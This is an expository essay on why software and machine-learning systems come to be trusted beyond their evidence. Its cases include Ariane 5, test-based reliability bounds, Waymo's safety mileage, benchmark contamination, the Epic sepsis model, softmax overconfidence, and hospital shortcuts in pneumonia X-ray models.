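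The units shut down because their specification required them to after any error of this kind. Its writers had random hardware faults in mind, which are unlikely to affect two units at the same moment, but identical software given nearly identical data will fail in both. In Scientific American's *Dealing with the unexpected*, the mathematician and computer scientist William Kahan criticizes the general habit of aborting programs. A later section discusses what a system should do instead.

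| Assumption | On Ariane 4 | On Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The horizontal bias fits into 16 bits during the first 40 seconds of flight | True, with a margin | False |
| There is a reason to keep alignment running after lift-off | True, in case of a late hold in the countdown | False |
| If one unit fails, the other will probably still work | True for random hardware faults, false for software errors | The same |

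The last assumption was no safer on Ariane 4, but the software error never occurred there, so it did no harm.

The case fits Smith's argument well in one respect, because the units did what their specification required when they shut down. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board noted that the supplier was "only following the specification given to it". The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of that specification. The omission carried over into the tests, and nobody ran the unit through a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. In simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced both units with software models.

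In another respect, the case counts against Smith's claim that simulations can test only how a program relates to a model, not how the model relates to the world. The board concluded that feeding the unit simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. After the accident, simulations with the real software and the recorded trajectory reproduced it. A simulation can find a false assumption if its data come from people with a better model than the program's designers had. The trajectory was unforeseen only in the design of this code, since other people on the project had planned it.

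The board also criticized the view that software should be "considered correct until it is shown to be at fault". People who hold this view are reasoning by default, which has the same weakness in people as in programs. The engineers had no evidence of anything abnormal because nobody had compared the horizontal bias with the new trajectory. The board recommended assuming instead that software is faulty until the best current methods show that it is correct.

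### Software for a war nobody has fought

The Ariane engineers could have looked up the trajectory. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, described a case in which nobody could look up the equivalent information. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he thought nobody could trust the software the plan required.

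The software would have to identify warheads, tell them apart from decoys and direct weapons at them. Programmers must make assumptions about how the targets behave to decide how often the system samples its sensors and how it filters out noise. But the enemy designs both the warheads and the decoys, and could change some of their characteristics on the day of the battle. The enemy could also destroy an unpredictable part of the computer network.

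Programmers usually discover false assumptions when people use the software, and then correct them. Parnas described programmers who flew by helicopter to Navy ships to modify software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. He thought software becomes reliable only through such changes. But a missile defence system would get no realistic test before the war, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to fix the software.

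Better methods of writing software would not make up for this. Parnas had spent years on a Navy project that showed how to write complete and precise requirements before any code. He found that people can do this easily only when they have built a similar system before, and nobody had built a system like this one. Proving the program correct would not help either. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, but even if size were no obstacle, there was no specification to prove this program against. If somebody wrote one, it might be wrong or incomplete.

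He concluded that nobody would have good grounds for believing the software would work the first time, though it conceivably might. Any high estimate of its competence would therefore be a guess.

The Ariane 5 engineers had what Parnas thought necessary, long experience with a very similar system, but their false assumption came from that experience. Such experience helps only if the two systems are alike in the respects that matter. Designers' tests and records of past success often fail to show whether they are, which is the subject of the next section.

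Many software engineers would reply that Smith and Parnas underrate specification and proof. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepts much of Smith and Parnas's diagnosis. It attributes only a tiny share of the failures due to developers' mistakes to coding errors (3% in one study of fatal accidents) and says mistakes about requirements are by far the largest class. It warns that good data on software failures are scarce, so the 3% is not a firm general figure. It mostly avoids endorsing particular methods, but cites some evidence that an approach with formal specification and analysis becomes more cost-effective as the demands for dependability rise.

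Smith conceded part of this. He thought that attempting a proof is very useful, because it forces people to set out the model completely, and that they often find mistakes on the way. In the Ariane software, a proof that the conversion never fails would have required this premise about the horizontal bias $b$ at every time $t$ while alignment is running:

$$-32{,}768 \le b(t) \le 32{,}767$$

Nothing in the code guarantees this, so whoever wrote the proof would have had to justify it from a rocket's trajectory, and therefore to state which rocket. An engineer reusing the software on Ariane 5 would then have had a written condition to check.

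How much a proof exposes also depends on what the specification covers. If the Thule specification had required only that certain radar signals produce an alarm, a proof would not have involved the moon. If it had required an alarm *only when missiles are coming*, the proof would have needed the premise that nothing except missiles produces such signals. Writing that premise out makes it easier to think of exceptions. Smith observed that designers feel pressure towards the first, narrower kind of specification, because it is very hard to specify formally what people and the outside world will do.

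Writing down an assumption helps only if a knowledgeable person then questions it. The Air Force had listed meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but the moon still set off the alarm. When the Ariane partners discussed the unprotected variables, they agreed on a faulty argument. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board therefore recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, and that outside reviewers examine the substance of the arguments rather than check that a verification had been done.

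For Ariane 5, such a reviewer could have compared the premise with the planned trajectory. In a missile defence system, the corresponding premise would be about the enemy's decoys. A reviewer could see that the system depended on this premise but could not find out whether it was true.

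## Why testing and experience make designers overestimate coverage

Few projects have a reviewer who can check whether every assumption in the program is true, so most designers run the program many times and watch for failures. If they see none, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs and on how closely they resemble later use, but only the number is easy to measure.

### What a clean record can show

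Suppose a program fails on a share $p$ of cases, and each test is an independent draw from the same mix of cases as later use. The chance that $n$ tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To find out how large $p$ could be before a clean run becomes surprising, set this chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

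$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, all $n$ tests would pass less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on that rate.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people then use the program a million times a day, up to 300 failures a day would still be consistent with the tests, though the true number may well be zero.

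Another estimate deals with novelty instead of failure. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a kind never seen before is roughly

$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}$$

Suppose a company sorts 10,000 car trips by the situations they involved and finds 120 kinds that occurred on only one trip. The estimated chance that the next trip will be of a new kind is 120/10,000, or 1.2%, because 120 of the recorded trips were of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 9,999. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts, since a broad kind such as "pedestrian crossing the road" will be familiar after a day, while a narrow one such as "pedestrian crossing with a ladder in heavy rain" may not occur for years.

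If all 10,000 trips went well, the two estimates (1.2% of trips bring something new, but at most 0.03% should fail) are compatible as long as the program copes with most new situations. Each of the 120 rare kinds of trip was new when the car met it, and the car handled them all. Applying the rule of three to those 120 trips alone gives an upper bound of 2.5% for failures on rare kinds. Suppose the company then moves its cars to a city where 20% of trips are of a new kind. If these new kinds of trip are no harder than those in the old city, up to 0.5% of all trips (20% of 2.5%), or 5,000 in a million, could fail for this reason alone.

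Both estimates assume that use resembles testing, and running many tests does not make that true. In September 2004, a software failure at the Los Angeles air traffic control centre cut off voice contact between controllers and aircraft. According to the National Research Council, a countdown timer had reached zero and shut the system down. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but nobody followed the order. Even ten thousand one-hour tests would not have revealed the bug if each had begun with a restart.

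### Failure rates too low to measure

For some software, even 300 failures in a million uses would be far too many. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, which may be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

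Testing would still take too long if testers counted the improvement from each repair. Butler and Finelli showed this with data from an earlier experiment, in which six stages of repair reduced one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.08%. A curve fitted to the data implies that each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter, so the rate would reach the required level after 23 repairs. But each time failures become four times rarer, the next one takes four times as long to find, and the last of the 23 bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

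A third approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. A tester can measure the failure rate of each version and calculate the rate of joint failure. This calculation depends on the assumption of independence, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

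Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran all of them on a million inputs. The versions were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%. At that rate, independent versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs, but at least two versions failed on 1,255. Leveson later explained in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that programmers tend to go wrong on the same unusual or difficult inputs, though usually through different mistakes. A situation that one team didn't foresee is therefore more likely to be one that the other teams didn't foresee either. The two units on Ariane 5 were an extreme case because they ran identical software.

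Other researchers disputed how much the experiment proved. Butler and Finelli thought such experiments could refute independence but never establish it for very reliable systems. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. A tester who concluded that the versions were independent would then estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour, over 300 times too low.

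Butler and Finelli concluded that tests can't demonstrate the reliability required of aircraft software, so anyone who claims it has to argue from something else, such as the design or a proof. None of this shows that the software is unreliable.

### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars, taking 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the rate for human drivers. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This figure again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

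Measuring the rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. A count of $k$ random events has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}$, so a 95% margin of 20% either way requires

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{k}} = 0.20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 96$$

At human drivers' fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before companies released them to the public.

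At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It drove them while running a taxi service, so it gathered most of the evidence after release, as one would expect from Kalra and Paddock's argument.

The total is close to 275 million, but that figure holds only if there were no deaths. *Data*, a tucson.com article, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car killed them. The table shows how much the calculation depends on whether this death counts.

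| Deaths counted | 95% upper bound at 271.3 million miles, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |

Even without any deaths, the bound would be slightly above the human rate. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, national statistics count one death over the miles of both cars. When a Waymo car is in such a crash, the comparison counts the whole death over Waymo's miles alone. The national rate also includes freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Better matching could change the result in either direction, but three expected deaths would still be a small sample. The French technology site Clubic, in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, likewise notes that Waymo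 doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

The record is much stronger for injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but the 95% interval around it runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be a reduction of about 85%.

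Waymo produced these figures itself, and the human injury rate in the comparison depends on its method. For instance, Waymo raises that rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they had 81% fewer injury crashes. Their rate of all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

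So the mileage is good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes on surface streets in the five metropolitan areas it analysed. The company operates in 15 cities, according to Clubic. Waymo says the areas in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so a car that handled snow badly could have the same record. The comparison also leaves out freeways. In May 2026, according to *Data*, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal records showed no Waymo crash in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so anyone relying on crash counts alone would have had no reason to pause.

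The miles also come from many successive versions of the software. Pooling them assumes that no update made the cars worse, but an update can introduce defects that the old version's record doesn't reflect. The National Research Council cites a study of American medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, in which faulty software accounted for 242 recalls. In 192 of these, software maintenance had introduced the defect.

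### Test sets from the same source

Developers usually train a model on part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest, called the *held-out test set*. This test detects models that have only memorized their training examples. But if developers split one collection at random, both parts come from the same sources and period and have the same omissions, so the test can't detect how the collection differs from the world.

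In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured how much a test score could depend on one collection of images. They gathered 10,000 new images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Chance moves a score on 10,000 images by about one point at most, so it can't explain the drop. The classifiers' ranking stayed much the same, which counts against the idea that researchers had simply tuned the best ones to the old test set.

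Part of the drop came from a subtle difference in how the images were selected. The original makers had shown images to paid workers and kept those that enough of them matched to the label. Recht and colleagues tried to match how often workers agreed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that these votes are noisy. Some images get a high score by luck, so a new set chosen to match the original's measured agreement is a little harder. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The loss from truly equivalent images was therefore probably much smaller than it first appeared. This is only mildly reassuring for a designer, because experts trying to copy a test set still changed its difficulty without noticing, and ordinary users, who aren't trying to copy anything,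 will surely change it more.

Models with almost the same test score can also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. All 50 had almost the same accuracy on the ImageNet test set, but their accuracy varied much more on images degraded in certain ways, such as by coarse pixelation. The researchers found a similar pattern in models that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina, whose performance diverged when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

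They called this *underspecification*. The training data and the test score do not determine which of many models the designers will get, and those models differ in ways that matter later. Smith's factoring example is similar, since 1 and 14 satisfied the specification as well as 2 and 7 did. A developer who trains one model and sees a good score has no sign that another random start would have produced a model that works better or worse with an unfamiliar camera. Testing several models on deliberately altered data can reveal how much they differ, but only for alterations somebody thinks of.

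These experiments used image classifiers that are now old. With language models trained on much of the public internet, there is also a risk that the test questions were in the training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, and for some time developers treated scores on it as a main measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model may then pass by recalling a solution, which won't help it with unpublished problems.

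The audit also found faulty tests that make scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and judged that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. Since prior exposure makes scores too high, nobody can tell from a score alone whether it overstates or understates a model's ability. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure.

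### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals in the United States had the same problem with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it, of between 0.76 and 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

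Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. With 2,552 sepsis cases, chance could account for only about 0.01 of the AUC. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

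Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, which hospitals are supposed to do before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. A difference in definitions better explains part of the gap. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis from clinical criteria, whereas Epic had relied partly on billing codes, so the two figures measured somewhat different things.

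The timing of predictions probably mattered too. The model's inputs included doctors' orders, which change once a doctor suspects sepsis. A model can therefore score well by detecting that treatment has begun, which doesn't help the doctor. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) counted only scores from before clinicians had acted on a suspicion of sepsis, and the AUC fell to roughly 0.5. The developer's tests had included many predictions that came too late to help.

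Epic released a revised version in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, it used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and was meant to be trained on each hospital's own patients before use. Local training makes the training data more like the patients the model will be used on. But it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence of how well the system will work at the next, since the two hospitals will use different models.

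### When past success becomes the argument

A designer who states the bound $3/n$ and is wrong may have made no mistake, since a 95% bound is expected to fail sometimes. Overconfidence means believing something more strongly than the record supports. Pressure to save money or meet a deadline can lead to the same decisions as overconfidence, even among people who have doubts. Leveson's study of five spacecraft losses between 1996 and 1999, including Ariane 5, contains some evidence on both overconfidence and pressure.

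NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because ground software gave thruster data in English instead of metric units. Investigators found a widespread view in the project that "orbiting Mars is routine", because the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's navigation had worked well for 30 years. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of missions rather than the number of years. After a hypothetical 20 successes in a row, the chance of losing the next spacecraft could still be as high as 14%.

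According to the orbiter's developers, the team had reused software from an earlier Mars mission and replaced one equation. The old equation included the conversion factor, 4.45, but nothing in the code drew attention to it, and the new equation left it out. The team's acceptance test compared the software's output with a hand calculation that contained the same error. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, a second answer was of little use because the people who produced it were prone to the same mistake.

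In the same year, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant into the software. The program office had no full-time support for this software, which it considered "mature, stable" and believed "had not experienced problems in the past". Its risk analysis covered only problems from earlier launches, and none had involved the constants. The tests used default values instead of the flight values, so they would have passed regardless of what the engineer entered.

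The Titan office relied on the software's past record when it decided to spend its limited resources on hardware, which is some evidence of overconfidence. But the office had also halved its support for monitoring the software's development and testing since 1994. From the quotation, we can't tell whether the office saved money on the software because it believed the software was safe, or needed to save money and used the software's record as a reason.

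The evidence of pressure is clearer for the Mars Polar Lander, whose software probably shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. According to the official report, the project cut too many corners in proven engineering practice to meet its cost and schedule goals. That pressure was on a public budget, and the sepsis studies don't show whether a company's need to sell a product has the same effect. Epic had an obvious interest in good figures, but it could have got them through a poor choice of definition, without anyone intending to mislead.

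Leveson's study also has a limit that she partly acknowledges. After an accident, it is easy to name a test that would have caught the fault. She looked only at missions that failed. Teams whose spacecraft arrived safely may have been just as complacent, so her cases show that overconfidence and pressure were present, but not how much they raised the risk.

The most instructive of her cases may be SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and the European Space Agency. It had twice dropped into an emergency mode, and the operators had recovered it both times. They postponed a recommended review of the software and procedures because other work seemed more urgent. In June 1998 it went into the emergency mode again, and this time they lost contact for four months. The team had drawn its confidence from the two earlier recoveries, even though it had failed to prevent either emergency.

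## Why learned models are confident about unfamiliar inputs

The SOHO team became overconfident by reading too much into two recoveries. A trained classifier can be overconfident because of the formula that computes its confidence.

A classifier first computes a score, called a *logit*, for each class in its training data. A score can be any positive or negative number. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities:

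$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, and people usually take that probability as its confidence.

The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of these". A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must split 100% between the two even when the picture shows a plane. Its confidence in the likelier class is at least 50%, but both answers are wrong, so it overestimates its chance of being right by at least 50 percentage points. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.1%, so a classifier with more classes could in principle give the plane a suitably low confidence.

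Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Scores of 10.5 for cat and 10 for dog give a 62% probability of cat, and so do scores of −9.5 and −10. The high scores might come from a blurry photograph of a pet and the low ones from a photograph of a plane. The discarded level seems informative. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that on ImageNet the highest raw score can be a substantially better sign of an unfamiliar input than the highest probability.

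With two classes, the formula depends only on the difference $s$ between the scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose $s$ is a weighted sum of the input's measurements. Multiplying every measurement by 10 then multiplies $s$ by 10 as well.

| Input | Difference $s$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 62% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Multiplied by 100 | 50 | Practically 100% |

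The last input may resemble nothing in the training data. It is on the same side of the boundary between the classes as the original but much further away, and the formula assigns higher confidence to inputs further from the boundary. This is reasonable near the training data, where examples far from the boundary are usually clear, but further out there are no examples to check it against. Entering lengths in millimetres instead of centimetres would scale them by 10 in the same way.

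### The theorem about ReLU networks

Most networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave like one far from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for networks built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

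Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within region $l$, the scores follow a simple formula, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where each row of the matrix $V^l$ determines how the score of one class changes with the input. The theorem requires that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then, for almost every input $x$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

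$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the confidence approaches 100%.

This happens because the regions are convex, so a straight line from the origin through $x$ can't leave a region and later return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. Along the line in that region, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the score with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. Softmax turns that growing margin into a confidence close to 100%. "Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the highest rate.

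The requirement that no two rows be identical is weak, because identical rows would mean that two classes' scores change in exactly the same way throughout a region. Hein and colleagues thought this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks, the standard designs for images at the time. It doesn't cover transformers, the design behind current language models, because their attention layers don't divide the input space into regions with linear formulas. The theorem also relies on multiplying an input by a large number, which can't be done with a sentence.

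Softmax gives high confidence far from the training data only if the scores keep growing with distance. In a *radial basis function network*, each score is instead a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero, and Hein and colleagues showed that the confidence approaches $1/K$, an even split among the $K$ classes.

### Familiar features in unfamiliar inputs

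Many real inputs are bounded, which limits what the theorem implies. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an image can't be scaled up forever. To check whether this removes the problem, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. For four networks trained in the usual way, confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

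Those images were chosen to cause trouble. With ordinary unfamiliar images, the confidence depended on more than how different they were. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing, 49% on grey photographs and 46% on noise. Letters are the most similar to digits, and they received the highest confidence. (A few letters, such as O, can also pass for digits.)

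The pattern was less clear for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified new photographs of the same classes correctly 91% of the time, with an average confidence of 95%. Its confidence was 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which none of its ten answers could be right. It was 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects and animals, and 83% on noise.

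Hein and colleagues then trained a version of this network to have low confidence on noise. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100. Lowering confidence far from the training data therefore did not lower it on the photographs most like the training images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, attribute this confidence to training, which only requires a classifier to learn the features that separate its own classes. When they showed dogs to a network trained on planes, cats and trucks, its internal representations of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. Dogs have the fur and legs that distinguish cats from trucks, and training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. Because the network can only choose among its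 three classes, "cat" is the best label for a dog, and the network assigns it with high confidence.

Networks can also have low confidence in images from the same source as their training data. Li and colleagues found that networks are less confident about ImageNet photographs that show several objects, which may have several correct labels. Softmax confidence mainly reflects how hard it is to choose between the known classes. Consistent with this, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were best at detecting a network's ordinary mistakes, while other scores were often better on unfamiliar inputs.

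### Three kinds of shift

A whole collection of inputs can also change in different ways, which affect confidence differently. Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct label. The examples in the table come from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

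| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Covariate shift* | How common different inputs are, $P(x)$ | The right label for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | One department's scanners store images with inverted colours, so air looks white |
| *Label shift* | How common each label is, $P(y)$ | What inputs with a given label look like, $P(x \mid y)$ | 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays have the label pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH |
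| *Concept shift* | The right label for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Possibly everything visible in the input | Mount Sinai's labels count pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the others are stricter |

Under covariate shift, the correct answers don't change. For example, an inverted image still shows the same lungs. But the model may never have learned the correct answers for the new inputs.

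Label shift can make confidence wrong even when an X-ray looks familiar. Suppose a shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate, seeing it raises the odds of pneumonia from 0.52 to 2.08, a probability of 68%. At the NIH's rate, the probability is only 5%. A model that learned the Mount Sinai figure would overestimate the probability by 63 percentage points at the NIH, although it would still rank patients there correctly.

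Under concept shift, the input may contain no sign that anything has changed. A model that reproduces Mount Sinai's labelling will sometimes be wrong by another hospital's standards on an identical image, and someone has to compare the hospitals' labels to discover this.

Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Mount Sinai's high rate of pneumonia probably came partly from looser labels and partly from sicker patients, many of them too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

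### How a model learned to recognize hospitals

These differences between hospitals gave the pneumonia models a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the designers wanted the model to learn. If most pneumonia cases come from one hospital, a model can predict the label nearly as well by recognizing the hospital as by examining the lungs.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for over 99.9% of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. But the network didn't depend on the token, since most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

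A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH ranked new X-rays from the same two hospitals with an AUC of 0.931. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the model's AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

This pattern suggests a shortcut, but the hospitals differed in many ways. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. They tested each model on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

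| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. As the rates became more unequal, the model looked better at those hospitals, and the gap between its performance there and in Indiana grew.

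The evidence that the shortcut made the models worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% intervals for the scores of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819). With the full data, the model trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana (0.815) than the models trained on one (0.725 and 0.756), though these intervals overlap too. There is stronger evidence that the shortcut inflated the score at the familiar hospitals, which raised the designers' estimate of the model far more than its competence.

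A shortcut also affects confidence in individual cases, because the model computes its answer and its confidence from the same features. If a new hospital's images resemble Mount Sinai's, the model assigns a higher probability of pneumonia whatever the lungs look like.

Training at a single hospital would not necessarily prevent this. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 test images, and the inpatients had more pneumonia (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through images by hand.

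Testing a model at other hospitals can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model that detects tubes may do well at every hospital. But it would miss a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet. The Epic sepsis model had a similar weakness, because its inputs included doctors' orders.

### Measuring and correcting confidence

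Researchers usually summarize how far confidence departs from accuracy by the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort a model's answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 answers with 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 10 = 7$ percentage points.

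Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. It also ignores discrimination, so the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day gets a perfect score. And the result depends somewhat on how researchers choose the bins.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The newer network was more accurate but less well calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5 percentage points, against 4.9 for the old one.

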